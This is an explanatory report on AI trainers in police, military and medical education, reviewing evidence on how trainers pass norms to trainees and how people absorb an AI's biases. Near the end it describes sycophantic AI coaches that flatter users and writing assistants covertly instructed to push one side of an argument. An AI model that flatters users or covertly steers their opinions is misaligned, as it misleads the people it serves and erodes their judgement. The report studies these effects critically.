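# The values AI systems pass on when they train soldiers, police officers and clinicians

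## What are AI trainers, and how can training carry values?

Soldiers, police officers and clinicians learn much of their work by rehearsing it. Police recruits question people playing suspects, medical students take histories from actors playing patients, and young military officers fight battles on maps. People have long run these rehearsals, but since about 2023, AI systems built on large language models (programs that read and produce ordinary language) have taken over parts of the work. An AI trainer is any AI system used in professional training to play people, write or judge scenarios, score trainees, or coach them.

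Rehearsal teaches skills, such as how to phrase a question or where to place a unit. It also teaches norms, which are the standards of conduct professionals act on, whether written down or not. These include how long to keep talking before using force and whose distress is worth stopping for. Human trainers have always passed on norms along with skills. An AI trainer can do the same, and one product can do it in many agencies at once. No published study appears to have measured professionals' norms before and after AI-run training, so most of what we can say about the risk comes from how the systems work and from evidence in related fields.

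### Five jobs

The most visible job of AI trainers is playing people. MILO Range, a US maker of police simulators, sells an AI feature that lets characters in its virtual-reality (VR) scenarios hold unscripted conversations with officers. According to Police Magazine's *First Look* (2025), the instructor picks a character, then sets how compliant it will be and which key phrases it should use. A specialist at the company says officers who finish a scenario can't warn others what to expect, because the character answers each officer differently.

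The police equipment company Axon has built a more elaborate system for training verbal skills. According to Axon (2025), software turns the officer's speech into text and identifies the intent behind it. A set of rules then steers the character's reaction according to the officer's tone, the trust the officer has built and the progress of de-escalation. De-escalation means using words and actions to lower tension and avoid or reduce force. A language model determines what happens next, based on the character's task and personality, the setting and the conversation so far. In Axon's example, a noise complaint at a motel, a calm character may turn defensive or confrontational if the officer sounds impatient, and an agitated one may settle if the officer takes time. Somebody had to decide what earns trust in this system, just as an instructor at MILO decides how far talking will work.

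In medicine the simulated person is usually a patient. *Embracing the Future of Medical Education With Large Language Model–Based Virtual Patients* (Zeng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 28 studies of these virtual patients. The characters include a mother expecting a premature birth, a woman with an abnormal mammogram and a child who has survived abuse. In 20 of the 23 studies that tried out a virtual patient, the builders did not train the model further. Those who described their method wrote a prompt, a text instruction that sets out the case and often how the patient behaves, speaks and feels. The general-purpose model fills in whatever the prompt leaves open.

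AI trainers also write scenarios. Corson and Kuemmerlein (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe using AI this way in Operation Sluss-Tiller, the final exercise of the US Army course for civil affairs soldiers, who deal with civilian authorities and populations. The two majors run the exercise and the course. When the story had to move from counterinsurgency to large-scale combat, a team of two used AI to rewrite more than 2,000 pages of material. During the exercise, the AI drafts news articles, social media posts and survey data in response to the students' actions. One sample prompt is for a biased article, from an anti-American point of view, about the aftermath of a friendly artillery strike. The AI also writes as a fire chief or a student activist whom the students have already met. Corson and Kuemmerlein insist that a human must treat everything the AI produces as a draft and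 approve it before release.

War games need an adjudicator, the person or system that decides what happens after a move. Generative AI now does this at the US Military Academy when cadets replay battles such as Austerlitz and Guadalcanal, according to the conference listing for Martin's *The Robot Referee* (2026). *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that a language model has played the higher headquarters at the Army's staff college.

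Scoring and coaching happen while the trainee is acting or afterward. WBAP's *Fort Worth Police Turn To AI For Real-Time De-Escalation Training* (2026) reports that police in Fort Worth, Texas, are testing a system that scores officers' words in real time. A coach also tells the trainee what to do differently. Axon's MetaCoach, offered to workplaces including hospitals, lets a learner talk to a virtual character, such as an angry visitor, and then gives detailed feedback. Axon advertises that the guidance follows the customer's policies.

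One system can do nearly all of this. *Designing A Generative AI Platform For Tactical Training Of Junior Officers* describes a platform, not yet built, in which AI writes the scenario, plays the enemy, referees the game and then explains to the cadet how each decision compared with military doctrine. The referee and the opponent have separate roles and separate knowledge of the battlefield. According to the paper, the public doctrine such a platform would rely on may contain institutional biases. A cadet could then meet the same assumption in the briefing, the enemy's conduct, the referee's rulings and the feedback, with nothing in the game to contradict it.

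### What is in routine use

Much of this is still being tested. MILO was selling its feature as an add-on by May 2025, but there is no public count of the agencies that use it. That same month, Axon wrote that agencies were trying out its verbal skills module and that it planned a general release in the United States and Canada late that year. Fox News' *Police agents train with virtual reality* gives Axon's figure of more than 1,500 agencies, but this covers all of the company's VR training, including scenarios filmed with live actors, so it does not show how many officers have talked to an AI character. *Harnessing AI and Learning Design to Strengthen Police Training* (Buckingham, 2026) describes AI interview practice at a university police academy in Illinois, where the researcher Jen Whiting and two collaborators are still developing the platform.

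Medicine has more research on AI trainers but little sign of routine use. Of the 28 studies that Zeng and colleagues found, 26 dated from the two most recent years. Most evaluations measured users' opinions of the experience, and only five of 23 measured learning objectively. *AI-Mediated Relational Competence in Medical Education* (McGrath, 2026) cites a survey in which the share of US medical schools with AI in the curriculum rose from 53% in 2023 to 77% in 2024, but these figures cover AI in general, not AI trainers specifically.

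Operation Sluss-Tiller comes closest to routine use, since it is the regular final exercise of an established course and its managers treat AI as part of how they run it. Adoption could be quick elsewhere. In October 2026 the training company Vector Solutions added AI scenarios with personal feedback to workplace courses on topics such as harassment and workplace violence. Halldale's *AI Scenarios Replace Multiple-Choice in Safety Training* reports that those courses reach nearly a million learners a year. They do not teach police or clinical skills, but they show that customers have little to do when a vendor adds an AI trainer to something they already buy.

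Vendors test their systems. Axon analysed 1,564 character responses from 30 training sessions and judged them highly valid, consistent and appropriate. It also ran 869 test cases for each racial group, changing only the character's stated race, and found no significant difference in the responses. Both tests examined what the character says, but not what an officer believes about suspects or force after a month of talking to it.

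### Written standards and the hidden curriculum

Each of the three professions has an official standard for its most serious decisions. Rules of engagement are a military's orders on when, where and how its troops may use force. They can be stricter than the law of war, and commanders can change them from one operation to the next. A use-of-force policy is a police agency's written rules on when officers may use force and how much. Clinicians are held to the standard of care, meaning the care that a reasonably competent practitioner in the same field would give in similar circumstances. Courts and professional bodies work out this standard from guidelines, expert opinion and accepted practice, because no single document contains it.

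All three standards depend on words like "reasonable" and "necessary". Trainees learn what those words mean largely by watching cases and practising on them, so training can teach something the standards do not contain.

Medical educators use the term "hidden curriculum" for what students learn outside their official teaching. The sociologist Frederic Hafferty brought the idea into the study of medical schools in the 1990s. *The hidden curriculum, ethics teaching, and the structure of medical education* (1994), which Hafferty wrote with Ronald Franks, presents all of medical education as moral training, with ethics classes as one small part. On this view, most of what forms a doctor's professional identity happens outside the official courses. In *Beyond curriculum reform* (1998), Hafferty urged schools to look at what students learn instead of what they are taught, and named four places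 to search: the institution's policies, evaluations, resource decisions and slang. AAMC's *Navigating the hidden curriculum in medical school* quotes Hafferty's comparison to a speed limit, where drivers see the number on the sign but also know how fast they can go without getting a ticket.

A later paper, *The Role of the Hidden Curriculum in "On Doctoring" Courses* (Hafferty, Gaufberg and O'Donnell, 2015), separates the formal curriculum, which is what a school states, from three other kinds of teaching. The informal curriculum is unscripted teaching, for instance at the bedside, and everyone involved may be well aware of it. The hidden curriculum, strictly defined, is the norms and values that an organisation's structure and culture convey without anyone having set out to teach them. The null curriculum is what a school teaches by leaving something out, so that students conclude it cannot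 matter much. Most people use "hidden curriculum" more loosely to cover all three, meaning whatever training teaches through its habits, rewards and examples rather than its stated content. A hidden curriculum need not be harmful, since students can also learn from seeing senior doctors apologise to patients for their mistakes.

In a case from the same paper that bears directly on scoring, a first-year student was interviewing an actor who played a patient, while working through a checklist and trying to remember the memory aids for showing empathy. When the student asked about her children, the patient looked at the floor, teared up and said she was worried about her daughter. The student then asked whether she had other children, and whether there was any diabetes or heart disease in the family. The checklist was meant to help beginners take a good history, but using it here taught the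 student to finish the list.

Trainees can also infer what a program takes seriously, without being told, from the hours it gives each subject. The Policing Project's *Rethinking Response Part Three* reports that US police recruits spend an average of 168 hours on weapons, defensive tactics and use of force, while officers typically get ten hours on mental health intervention.

Hafferty's account rests mainly on observation and argument, though some survey evidence supports the gap it describes. According to the AAMC, the American College of Physicians found in 2018 that more than half of medical students had noticed a disconnect between what they were explicitly taught and what they perceived in their teachers' behaviour. This finding does not show whether students act on the hidden lesson.

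### Stated, rewarded and learned

An AI trainer responds to everything a trainee does, and some of its responses feel like success to the trainee. We therefore need to distinguish between what the agency says it teaches, what the trainer rewards, and what the trainee learns.

Suppose a police instructor tells recruits on the first morning of a course that force is a last resort, in line with agency policy. The recruits then work through twenty simulated calls. In every one, the character turns violent whatever the recruit says, and the session ends when the recruit fires or uses a Taser. A screen then shows the recruit's reaction time. The AI trainer has rewarded a fast draw, although the agency's stated norm is restraint. Two recruits with identical scores could learn different things from this. One may come away believing that talk is what happens before the fight, and may start watching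 hands instead of listening. Another, who distrusts simulators, may decide that the characters' violence is just how the machine behaves and apply none of it to real calls.

Training can emphasise force even if nobody intended it to. Policing Project notes that many vendors sell VR programmes centred on weapons and use of force, and a department can simply buy what is on offer.

It can be hard to tell what a trainee has learned from an AI trainer. At the Illinois academy, a trainee gave up five minutes into an AI interview that usually takes half an hour. He said he had made a mistake and would need 20 minutes to regain the character's trust, so he would start again. Whiting sees this as the benefit of the system, because the trainee recognised his error and it harmed nobody. That is a fair reading, but restarting also let him avoid repairing the relationship, and he could not restart an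 interview with a real witness. Buckingham's account does not settle whether he learned to recognise such mistakes or to start again instead of repairing them.

A trainer that teaches the wrong norm well is harder to catch than one that teaches a skill badly. If the software mishears certain accents, or a virtual patient's symptoms do not fit the disease, trainees end up worse at interviewing or diagnosis, and an ordinary competence test has a good chance of showing it. Axon lists stopping a patient from leaving the unit among the situations MetaCoach can simulate. Suppose a hospital's system counted every patient who stays as a success. Nurses could become calm, clear and persuasive, and improve on any measure of communication, without ever practising how to judge whether the patient has the right to leave.

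Evidence that AI trainers teach effectively cannot settle that question. *Using large language model–based artificial intelligence (AI) suspects* (2026) offers preliminary evidence that interviewers who practise on AI suspects go on to apply a technique for using evidence in mock interviews. The same effectiveness would also help trainees retain a wrong norm, and an agency that tested only for competence would see only that their skills had improved.

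## Do human trainers change how professionals later behave?

The worry about AI trainers depends on the assumption that trainees carry a trainer's habits into their work. If police recruits ignored their instructors' views on force, an AI trainer built with the wrong aims would waste their time but do little other harm. The best evidence comes from policing, where researchers have followed officers for years after training. Some norms pass from trainer to trainee, at least when the two spend weeks together. Results for short courses are less consistent.

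### Recruits and their first field trainers

In most US police departments, recruits who have finished the academy spend several months on patrol with an experienced colleague, called a field training officer. In *The Effect of Field Training Officers on Police Use of Force*, Adger, Ross and Sloan (2023) asked whether Dallas recruits who rode with a more forceful trainer later used more force themselves.

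Simply comparing the two groups of recruits could mislead, because the groups may have differed before training. Commanders might send the toughest recruits to the toughest trainers, or recruits might seek out trainers who suit them. The groups could then behave differently later even if the trainers changed nobody. This problem, called selection, affects most research on training.

The Dallas police department paired recruits with trainers in a way that was close to random. It sent each recruit to one of seven divisions according to staffing needs, and commanders there assigned trainers without regard to the recruits' characteristics or academy results. Recruits had no say, and the pairing was unrelated to how they were likely to behave. As a check, Adger and colleagues tested whether trainers' characteristics, including their past use of force, were correlated with recruits' age, race,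 sex or hiring date. Only one of 35 correlations was statistically significant, which is no more than chance would produce.

They then had to measure how forceful each trainer was. They linked 3.9 million emergency calls from 2013 to 2019 to the department's force reports, and worked out how often each trainer's calls had ended in force before a given recruit arrived. The estimate allowed for the neighbourhood, the time, the type and urgency of the call, and the number of officers present. Force is rare, so a trainer who had answered few calls could look violent or gentle by luck. To correct for this, they multiplied each trainer's estimate by

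σ²(between) / [σ²(between) + σ²(within) / N]

where σ²(between) is the variance in force between trainers, σ²(within) is the variance among a single trainer's calls, and N is the number of calls. When N is small, the fraction is small and pulls the estimate toward the average. With thousands of calls it approaches one and leaves the estimate almost alone.

Finally, they compared recruits who had joined the same division in the same year. If a trainer's past use of force was one standard deviation higher, the recruit was 12% more likely to use force on any given call after training. That standard deviation is large, equal to 138% of the average rate. The absolute effect is small, because only about 1.2 calls in 1,000 ended in force. A 12% increase therefore adds one or two uses of force per 10,000 calls.

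The estimate is also less certain than it first appears. Adger and colleagues randomly reassigned trainers to recruits 1,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce a result this strong. It did so 80 times with every control included, more than the usual limit of 50, and about ten times with fewer controls.

The working paper covered 411 recruits. The American Economic Review published a later version in May 2026, with an appendix that covers 521, and the result held up. Northeastern University's *Police recruits learn a lot from their field training officers* now puts the increase in recruits' use of force at 14% to 18%. The university attributes this to "even a slightly higher propensity" among trainers, which understates the gap between trainers that the original estimate assumed.

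In the working paper, the trainers' estimated effect was positive in every six-month period for two and a half years, then shrank as the data became sparser. Matthew Ross, one of the three researchers, told Northeastern that the effect lasted as long as the team could track it. The data cover less than seven years, so they can't support his further claim that it can last an entire career.

Only 98 of the 411 recruits had been at a call that ended in force during their training, and the trainer's influence was no weaker among the rest, so recruits can't simply have copied violence they saw. Adger and colleagues conclude that trainers pass on a sense of when force is appropriate. The data do not show how, but trainers had many opportunities, since they answered calls with their recruits for weeks and evaluated them almost daily. Ross met 30-year veterans who could still quote their trainer's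 one-liners. *Socialization of Police Violence* (Rizer, 2025), which draws on fieldwork in three US departments, likewise describes field trainers as key to passing on an organisation's norms. Medical educators call something similar a hidden curriculum.

The extra force does not seem to come from recruits working harder. In the published appendix, Adger and colleagues found that a trainer's forcefulness had no significant effect on how often recruits made arrests. Northeastern reports that the recruits of forceful trainers used more force in encounters without an arrest, and made more misdemeanour arrests that prosecutors did not pursue.

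Dallas recruits spent seven weeks with each of three trainers, then returned to the first for a three-week evaluation. Only the first trainer's habits predicted a recruit's later use of force; the appendix's estimates for the other two are close to zero. Recruits may be influenced most by whoever trains them first, or they may pay most attention to the person who will decide whether they pass. The Dallas data can't separate these explanations. An AI trainer in the academy would reach recruits even earlier and might also evaluate them, but recruits may give less weight to software than to a colleague they depend on in the street.

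Other studies have similar findings but do less to rule out selection effects. The National Policing Institute reports that in Indianapolis, trainees took longer to use force for the first time if their trainers had used it less often. An older Dallas study, which Adger and colleagues discuss, attributed 26.5% of the variation in later complaints against recruits to their field trainers. That figure shows that complaints cluster by trainer, but not that trainers with many complaints produce recruits with many complaints.

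Some influences from colleagues fade quickly. *Peer Effects in Police Use of Force* (Holz, Rivera and Ba, 2023) studied officers whom a lottery had placed in the academy together. When one was injured on duty, the others became 7% more likely to use force over the following week, and then the effect faded. The injury apparently frightened officers for a few days, whereas weeks with a field trainer seem to have changed what trainees considered normal.

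### Courses

Most AI trainers will spend far less time with a trainee than a field trainer does. In that respect they resemble a course, and the results for courses vary.

The most encouraging evidence comes from Chicago, where Dube, MacArthur and Shah ran a randomised trial with 2,070 officers, nearly a fifth of the city's force (*A Cognitive View of Policing*, 2023). The course, Situational Decision-making, had four four-hour sessions. It taught officers to notice when stress was narrowing their view of a situation, for instance by leading them to assume the worst, and to look for other explanations of what they saw. Because officers were assigned to the course at random, later differences between those who took it and those who didn't can be attributed to the course.

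Over the next four months, trained officers used non-lethal force 23% less than the others. They also made 23% fewer discretionary arrests, for charges such as disorderly conduct, and lost fewer days to injuries on duty. Their general activity, which includes traffic stops and gun recoveries, did not fall, so they had not cut force by avoiding work. Lethal force, with 20 incidents in a year, was too rare for the trial to measure any effect on it.

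Although the course did not focus on race, arrests of Black people fell by 11%, while arrests of other groups did not change. This result bears directly on the hidden curriculum because the training altered conduct that it never explicitly addressed. The change was welcome, but a flawed course could have unplanned effects in the same way.

It is unclear how long the benefits lasted. Between five and twelve months after the course, the difference in force was no longer statistically significant, but the estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from the original 23% either. Dube and colleagues conclude that officers will need refresher training.

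Engel and Cherkauskas (2026), in *Reassessing Police De-escalation Training*, found only eight studies that measured officers' behaviour in the field rigorously enough to judge whether de-escalation training works. One was their own Indianapolis trial of ICAT, a course from the Police Executive Research Forum, an organisation of police leaders. The department trained 1,563 officers in stages, so those still waiting served as a comparison group. After eight hours of lectures and group discussion, use of force fell by 20% and injuries to members of the public fell by 25%. Injuries to officers did not change significantly. Engel and other colleagues had earlier evaluated ICAT in Louisville, Kentucky, where the department also trained officers in stages. Use of force there fell by about a quarter, according to City Journal's *Police De-Escalation Training*.

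A randomised trial in Virginia Beach had a different result. The department gave 294 officers eleven hours of training in communication and influence, partly through online practice. Researchers who watched body-worn camera footage found that trained officers used the skills more, but the trial found no effect on use of force. Perhaps officers did not use the new skills when they could have prevented force, or perhaps the officers' conduct had not been causing the force. Nix, who helped run the trial, points out in *Does De-Escalation Training Actually Reduce Police Use of Force?* that hardly any earlier study had checked whether officers used what they learned.

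If the Virginia Beach researchers had counted only use-of-force reports, they would have concluded that the course had no effect. An AI trainer could also change professionals' norms without changing the statistic their agency tracks.

Not all courses have shown an effect. The economist Danielle Nemschoff studied crisis intervention training, the most popular preparation for mental health calls among US police departments. Nemschoff compared officers who had taken it with officers who would take it later and found no statistically significant effect on arrests or the use of force.

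The effects of whole academies are harder to judge. *Creating Guardians or Warriors?* compares 133 US police departments in 2013. Departments used less deadly force if more of their officers came from academies without military-style stress training. But departments that choose gentler academies probably differ in other ways, such as their leadership or whom they hire. This is the selection problem again, and here there were no chance staffing assignments to solve it.

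The police studies suggest that the length and setting of training matter a great deal. Eight to sixteen hours of instruction sometimes changes conduct, though nobody has established for how long, while seven weeks beside a senior officer affects it for years. An AI trainer falls somewhere between the two. Its sessions may be short, but unlike a classroom instructor, it responds to everything the trainee does and can be available every week.

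### Doctors and soldiers

Evidence from medicine covers a longer stretch of careers, but it lacks anything like Dallas's near-random pairing. In *Evaluating Obstetrical Residency Programs Using Patient Outcomes* (2009), David Asch and colleagues grouped obstetricians practising in Florida and New York by the hospital programme where they had trained. Mothers had noticeably more complications if their doctor came from one of the weaker programmes. Because better programmes may attract better graduates, they adjusted for scores in the national licensing examinations, and the ranking of programmes barely changed. Exam scores capture only part of what makes a good obstetrician, so selection could still explain some of the gap. Complications also reflect skill at least as much as norms.

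Spending comes closer to a norm, since it depends on how many tests and treatments a doctor thinks a patient ought to have. Candice Chen and colleagues (2014) compared US physicians who had trained in high-spending and low-spending regions. Those from high-spending regions later cost Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, more per patient, even after adjustment for where they now worked. The gap was widest among doctors in their first years of practice and absent among the most experienced. Medical graduates and hospitals choose each other, so doctors already inclined to spend more may have chosen to train in high-spending regions. But an inclination that existed before training would not obviously fade with years in practice, whereas a habit picked up in training might well fade.

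The military evidence is weaker still, because it relies on soldiers' own reports. Christopher Warner and colleagues (2011) assessed ethics training that a US Army brigade received while deployed in Iraq, in which leaders used film clips to start small-group discussions. In anonymous surveys after the training, fewer soldiers reported damaging civilian property unnecessarily, and more said they would report a comrade who mistreated a civilian. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so these changes may have occurred because the fighting changed between the surveys or because soldiers learned which answers their leaders wanted.

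The political scientist Andrew Bell has compared attitudes to restraint among cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, who train while attending ordinary universities. Any difference between the two groups could reflect who applies to West Point and whom it admits, rather than its training. Cadets' views about hypothetical civilians also may not predict how they would act in combat.

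### What scale changes

In the working paper, 232 first trainers handled the 411 Dallas recruits, or fewer than two each on average. A trainer who was unusually quick to use force, or unusually patient, could therefore affect only a couple of recruits during the study, and much of the difference between trainers evened out across the whole intake.

Suppose each trainer leans toward or away from force independently of the others, and the standard deviation of these leanings is s. If n trainers share the recruits equally, the average leaning across all recruits has a standard deviation of s/√n. With 232 trainers, that is about a fifteenth of s. Using the 12% figure from Dallas, the trainers' individual leanings would typically shift the recruits' overall use of force by less than 1%. If a single trainer taught everybody, a leaning of one standard deviation would shift it by the full 12%.

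This calculation uses an effect measured in human trainers, and nobody has shown that software has a comparable one (research on whether people take on an AI's opinions is a separate matter). It also makes the human system look better than it is, because trainers in one department share a culture, and a leaning they all share does not cancel out. In Dallas, field trainers as a group had used somewhat more force than other officers.

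Some humans reach many more people than a field trainer does. Law Officer's *Officers Use of Force in NYPD Precincts Tracks Who Is in Command* (2026) describes a study of New York's precinct commanders, who typically oversee 200 to 300 officers each. Because the department rotates commanders, and 40% of the 432 in the study led more than one precinct, the researchers, Jesper Asring Hansen and Jonas Krogh Madsen, could separate a commander's influence from the character of the precinct. Commanders accounted for 6.8% to 13.2% of the variation in force recorded during street stops. Yet even a commander reaches only a few hundred officers for about two years before being replaced, a limit that doesn't apply to an AI trainer sold to many agencies.

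Small effects on individuals also add up when a whole organisation is trained. The newsletter Tactical Science describes a randomised trial in an English police force in which twelve hours of scenario-based training changed individual officers only slightly but meaningfully reduced the use of force overall. Training could spread a harmful norm in the same way, without any one trainee's behaviour seeming alarming.

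Agencies can adjust their AI trainers, so trainees in different cities won't all have the same experience. But the settings leave some details open, such as how a frightened person reacts to a raised voice. If the underlying model tends to portray that reaction in a particular way, it will do so at every agency that uses it.

Such a habit is also harder to detect if every recruit in a department practises with the same AI trainer, because there is nobody to compare them with. Adger and colleagues could detect the human trainers' influence only because trainers differed and recruits were assigned to them more or less by chance. If an AI trainer led recruits to use more force, the increase might look like the result of a new policy or a more violent year. Introducing the software in stages, as Indianapolis did with its course, would allow a comparison for a while, but force is rare enough that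 a small department might still not detect an effect.

AI trainers have an advantage over human trainers because a vendor could correct a fault once for every later trainee, provided somebody had noticed it. Adger and colleagues estimate that replacing the most forceful tenth of Dallas trainers with officers like the least forceful tenth would cut overall force by about 5%. But a department would have to identify those trainers and find better ones, at a time when staff shortages have led some departments to lower their requirements for the job, according to Northeastern University.

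The correction would come too late for officers who had already trained on the faulty version. Departments might expect experienced colleagues to correct these officers on the job, but the Dallas findings are ambiguous about whether that would work. The first field trainer's influence was strong enough that it might override what a recruit had learned from software. However, the second and third trainers had no measurable effect, which suggests that once a recruit has settled on when to use force, later teachers struggle to change it.

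## Do people take on the leanings of an AI they work with?

Police recruits can pick up a field trainer's sense of when to use force, but they may not respond to software in the same way. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people worked with a biased or opinionated AI system and then made their own judgements. Their judgements generally shifted part of the way toward the AI's, and many people did not realise it. But most participants were students or online volunteers, and the researchers usually tested them within minutes of their work with the AI.

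Most of this research also treats the AI as an assistant rather than a teacher. *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People* (2024) notes this gap and describes a system meant to teach people to judge others fairly on their own.

### Errors that remain when the AI is gone

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to diagnose a made-up disease from pictures of tissue containing dark and light cells. For half the participants, mostly dark cells meant disease, and for the other half, mostly light cells did. Everyone practised the rule first. Some participants then saw a "positive" or "negative" label, supposedly from an AI, on each of 60 pictures. The label was correct for 50 pictures and wrong for all ten that had 40% dark cells and 60% light.

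In the second of three experiments, 199 online volunteers classified pictures, either with an AI's help or alone. Those with the AI misclassified 35% of the ten pictures with a 40/60 mix, which the AI labelled incorrectly, compared with 6% for those working alone. The researchers then switched the AI off and gave everyone 25 new pictures. People who had used the AI still misclassified 18% of the pictures with the 40/60 mix, compared with 5% for the others. Both groups made few mistakes on the mixes that the AI had labelled correctly.

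Five of the new pictures were exactly half dark and half light, so the rule did not cover them, and the AI had never labelled similar pictures. People who had used the AI classified an average of 2.9 of the five in the direction of its errors, compared with 2.2 for those who had not. The difference is small, but it suggests that the AI's users had learned a leaning they could apply to new cases.

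Vicente and Matute also consider the simpler explanation that people who had relied on the labels needed time to start looking carefully again. But that wouldn't readily explain the results for the evenly split pictures. In the third experiment, with 197 people, errors fell only from 37% to 33% after the AI was gone.

Half of the people in that experiment worked alone first and made errors on only 7% of the critical pictures. Their error rate rose to 37% when they began working with the AI, even though they had shown they could do the task without it. Noticing the AI's mistakes did not protect people either, although 81% of participants said they had noticed them.

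### Learning from an AI's answers

In the diagnosis task, people saw the AI's answer before giving their own. A trainer more often lets the trainee act and then responds. Glickman and Sharot (2024) used this order in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Their participants saw each set of twelve faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more happy or more sad. The sets were split evenly between the two.

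A first group of 50 people answered "sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot trained a neural network on those answers, and it answered "sad" 65% of the time. The network enlarged the bias because the human answers were inconsistent, and when an answer is hard to predict, guessing the more common one is right more often. When they trained it instead on accurate answers with a 3% tilt toward "sad", its bias stayed at 3%. When they trained it on random answers with the same tilt, it answered "sad" every time. An AI trainer built on the ratings of instructors who often disagree could exaggerate their shared leaning in the same way.

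Fifty new people then judged 300 sets. For each set, they gave an initial answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. The share of initial answers that were "sad" rose from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. They could not have been copying, because they had not yet seen the network's answer for that set. There was no such rise among people who saw other humans' answers instead of the network's.

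In another task, 120 people estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. One algorithm overstated the share by 25 percentage points on average, and after 30 rounds with it, people's own estimates had risen by about two points. In a follow-up, 50 people spent five blocks with it, and their estimates rose by about five points. An accurate algorithm made people more accurate, so the same kind of learning can help or harm. Participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had influenced them equally.

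In both tasks, the AI was still responding between judgements. Glickman and Sharot tested people after exposure in an experiment with Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When the researchers asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed white men. Participants picked the person most likely to be a financial manager from six faces, viewed the generated images for a second and a half at a time, and then chose again. They picked white men 32% of the time before viewing the images and 38% afterwards, while the choices of a comparison group that viewed abstract patterns did not shift. Glickman and Sharot leave open how long such effects last.

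### Opinions

Many professional norms are more like opinions than counts of cells or dots. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Two groups had a writing assistant, built on the early large language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their text and had hidden instructions to argue for one side.

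People who wrote with an AI assistant whose suggestions favoured social media were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. That shift in opinion is about a fifth of a standard deviation, and suggestions critical of social media had a similar effect in the other direction. Of the people who already agreed with the suggestions they received, 10% noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed.

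*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a larger study that some of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, published in March 2026. In its first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Those with a biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale. People who read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing shifted less. About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its suggested words, and their opinions shifted too.

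In the second experiment, with 1,097 people, the researchers recorded opinions weeks in advance on issues such as the death penalty and fracking, so they could see whether individuals changed their minds. Again, people who used the assistant moved toward its position, and those without it did not. As Dolan points out, the researchers measured only short-term effects.

These results matter for AI coaches that help trainees explain their decisions. If an assistant keeps suggesting reasons why force was necessary while a recruit writes up a simulated shooting, the recruit might come to believe them. Neither study tested anything like this.

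An AI coach could also affect norms by being too agreeable. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues on AI systems that tell users what they want to hear. Such responses can increase people's trust in the AI while making them less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts, which clinicians and police officers need to do after a mistake.

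### Do warnings help?

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) repeated the diagnosis task with three kinds of message. In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and others read that 80% were correct. The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 people, used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table gives the percentage of errors on the type of picture that the AI always got wrong.

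| Experiment | What participants read about the AI | Errors with the AI | Errors after its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of its advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% of its advice is correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI to use | 4% | 6% |

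In every experiment, people who had read about the risk of error did better after the AI was removed than those who had not, but chance could explain the difference in the first and third, so the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Vicente and Matute stress that in the third experiment only the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never used the AI. That does not establish that the warned group did better than the unwarned one.

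In the first two experiments, the warnings also made no significant difference to how people judged the evenly split pictures. In the third, people who had used the AI leaned toward its errors on those pictures, although about half had read the warning.

The results for opinions are more discouraging. Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others afterwards, but according to Dolan, neither step reduced the shift. This may be because a warned person can look at the cells again, but has nothing to count when deciding whether the death penalty is right. Trainees learning what counts as "reasonable" force often have nothing to count either, so an agency shouldn't assume that a disclaimer at the start of a session will protect them.

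### From the laboratory to professional training

Repetition probably strengthens the effect. In Glickman and Sharot's experiments, participants' bias grew over successive blocks of trials within a single session. Training would spread many sessions over weeks, which might entrench a leaning or give trainees time to notice and reject it. Vicente and Matute cite a medical case reported by Kwong and colleagues, in which clinicians' decisions changed unintentionally after repeated exposure to an AI model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively picked up the model's criteria. The case is closer to professional life than the laboratory tasks, but a single case study is weak evidence that the model caused the change.

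Glickman and Sharot tested the effect of authority more directly. When participants in the faces task disagreed with an AI, they changed their answer 33% of the time, compared with 11% when they disagreed with a person. When the labels were swapped, participants changed their answer in 32% of disagreements if they wrongly believed that human answers came from an AI, and in 17% if they took the AI for a human. An AI trainer endorsed by an agency might influence recruits even more, or they might dismiss it as a video game.

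The effect of grading is more speculative. Glickman and Sharot paid small bonuses for good performance, and people still drifted toward the AI's bias. When an AI trainer scores trainees, however, agreeing with it raises their score even when it is wrong. This would give trainees a reason to adopt the behaviour it rewards during the course, but they might drop that behaviour once the scoring stops.

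These experiments did not test stress either. Jakesch and colleagues found that people who finished their posts in under 160 seconds wrote more in line with the assistant than those who took four to six minutes, but the hurried volunteers may simply have accepted convenient text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identifies a preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of over-reliance on automated systems. Stress could make trainees take more shortcuts, but whether this would affect their lasting norms is conjecture.

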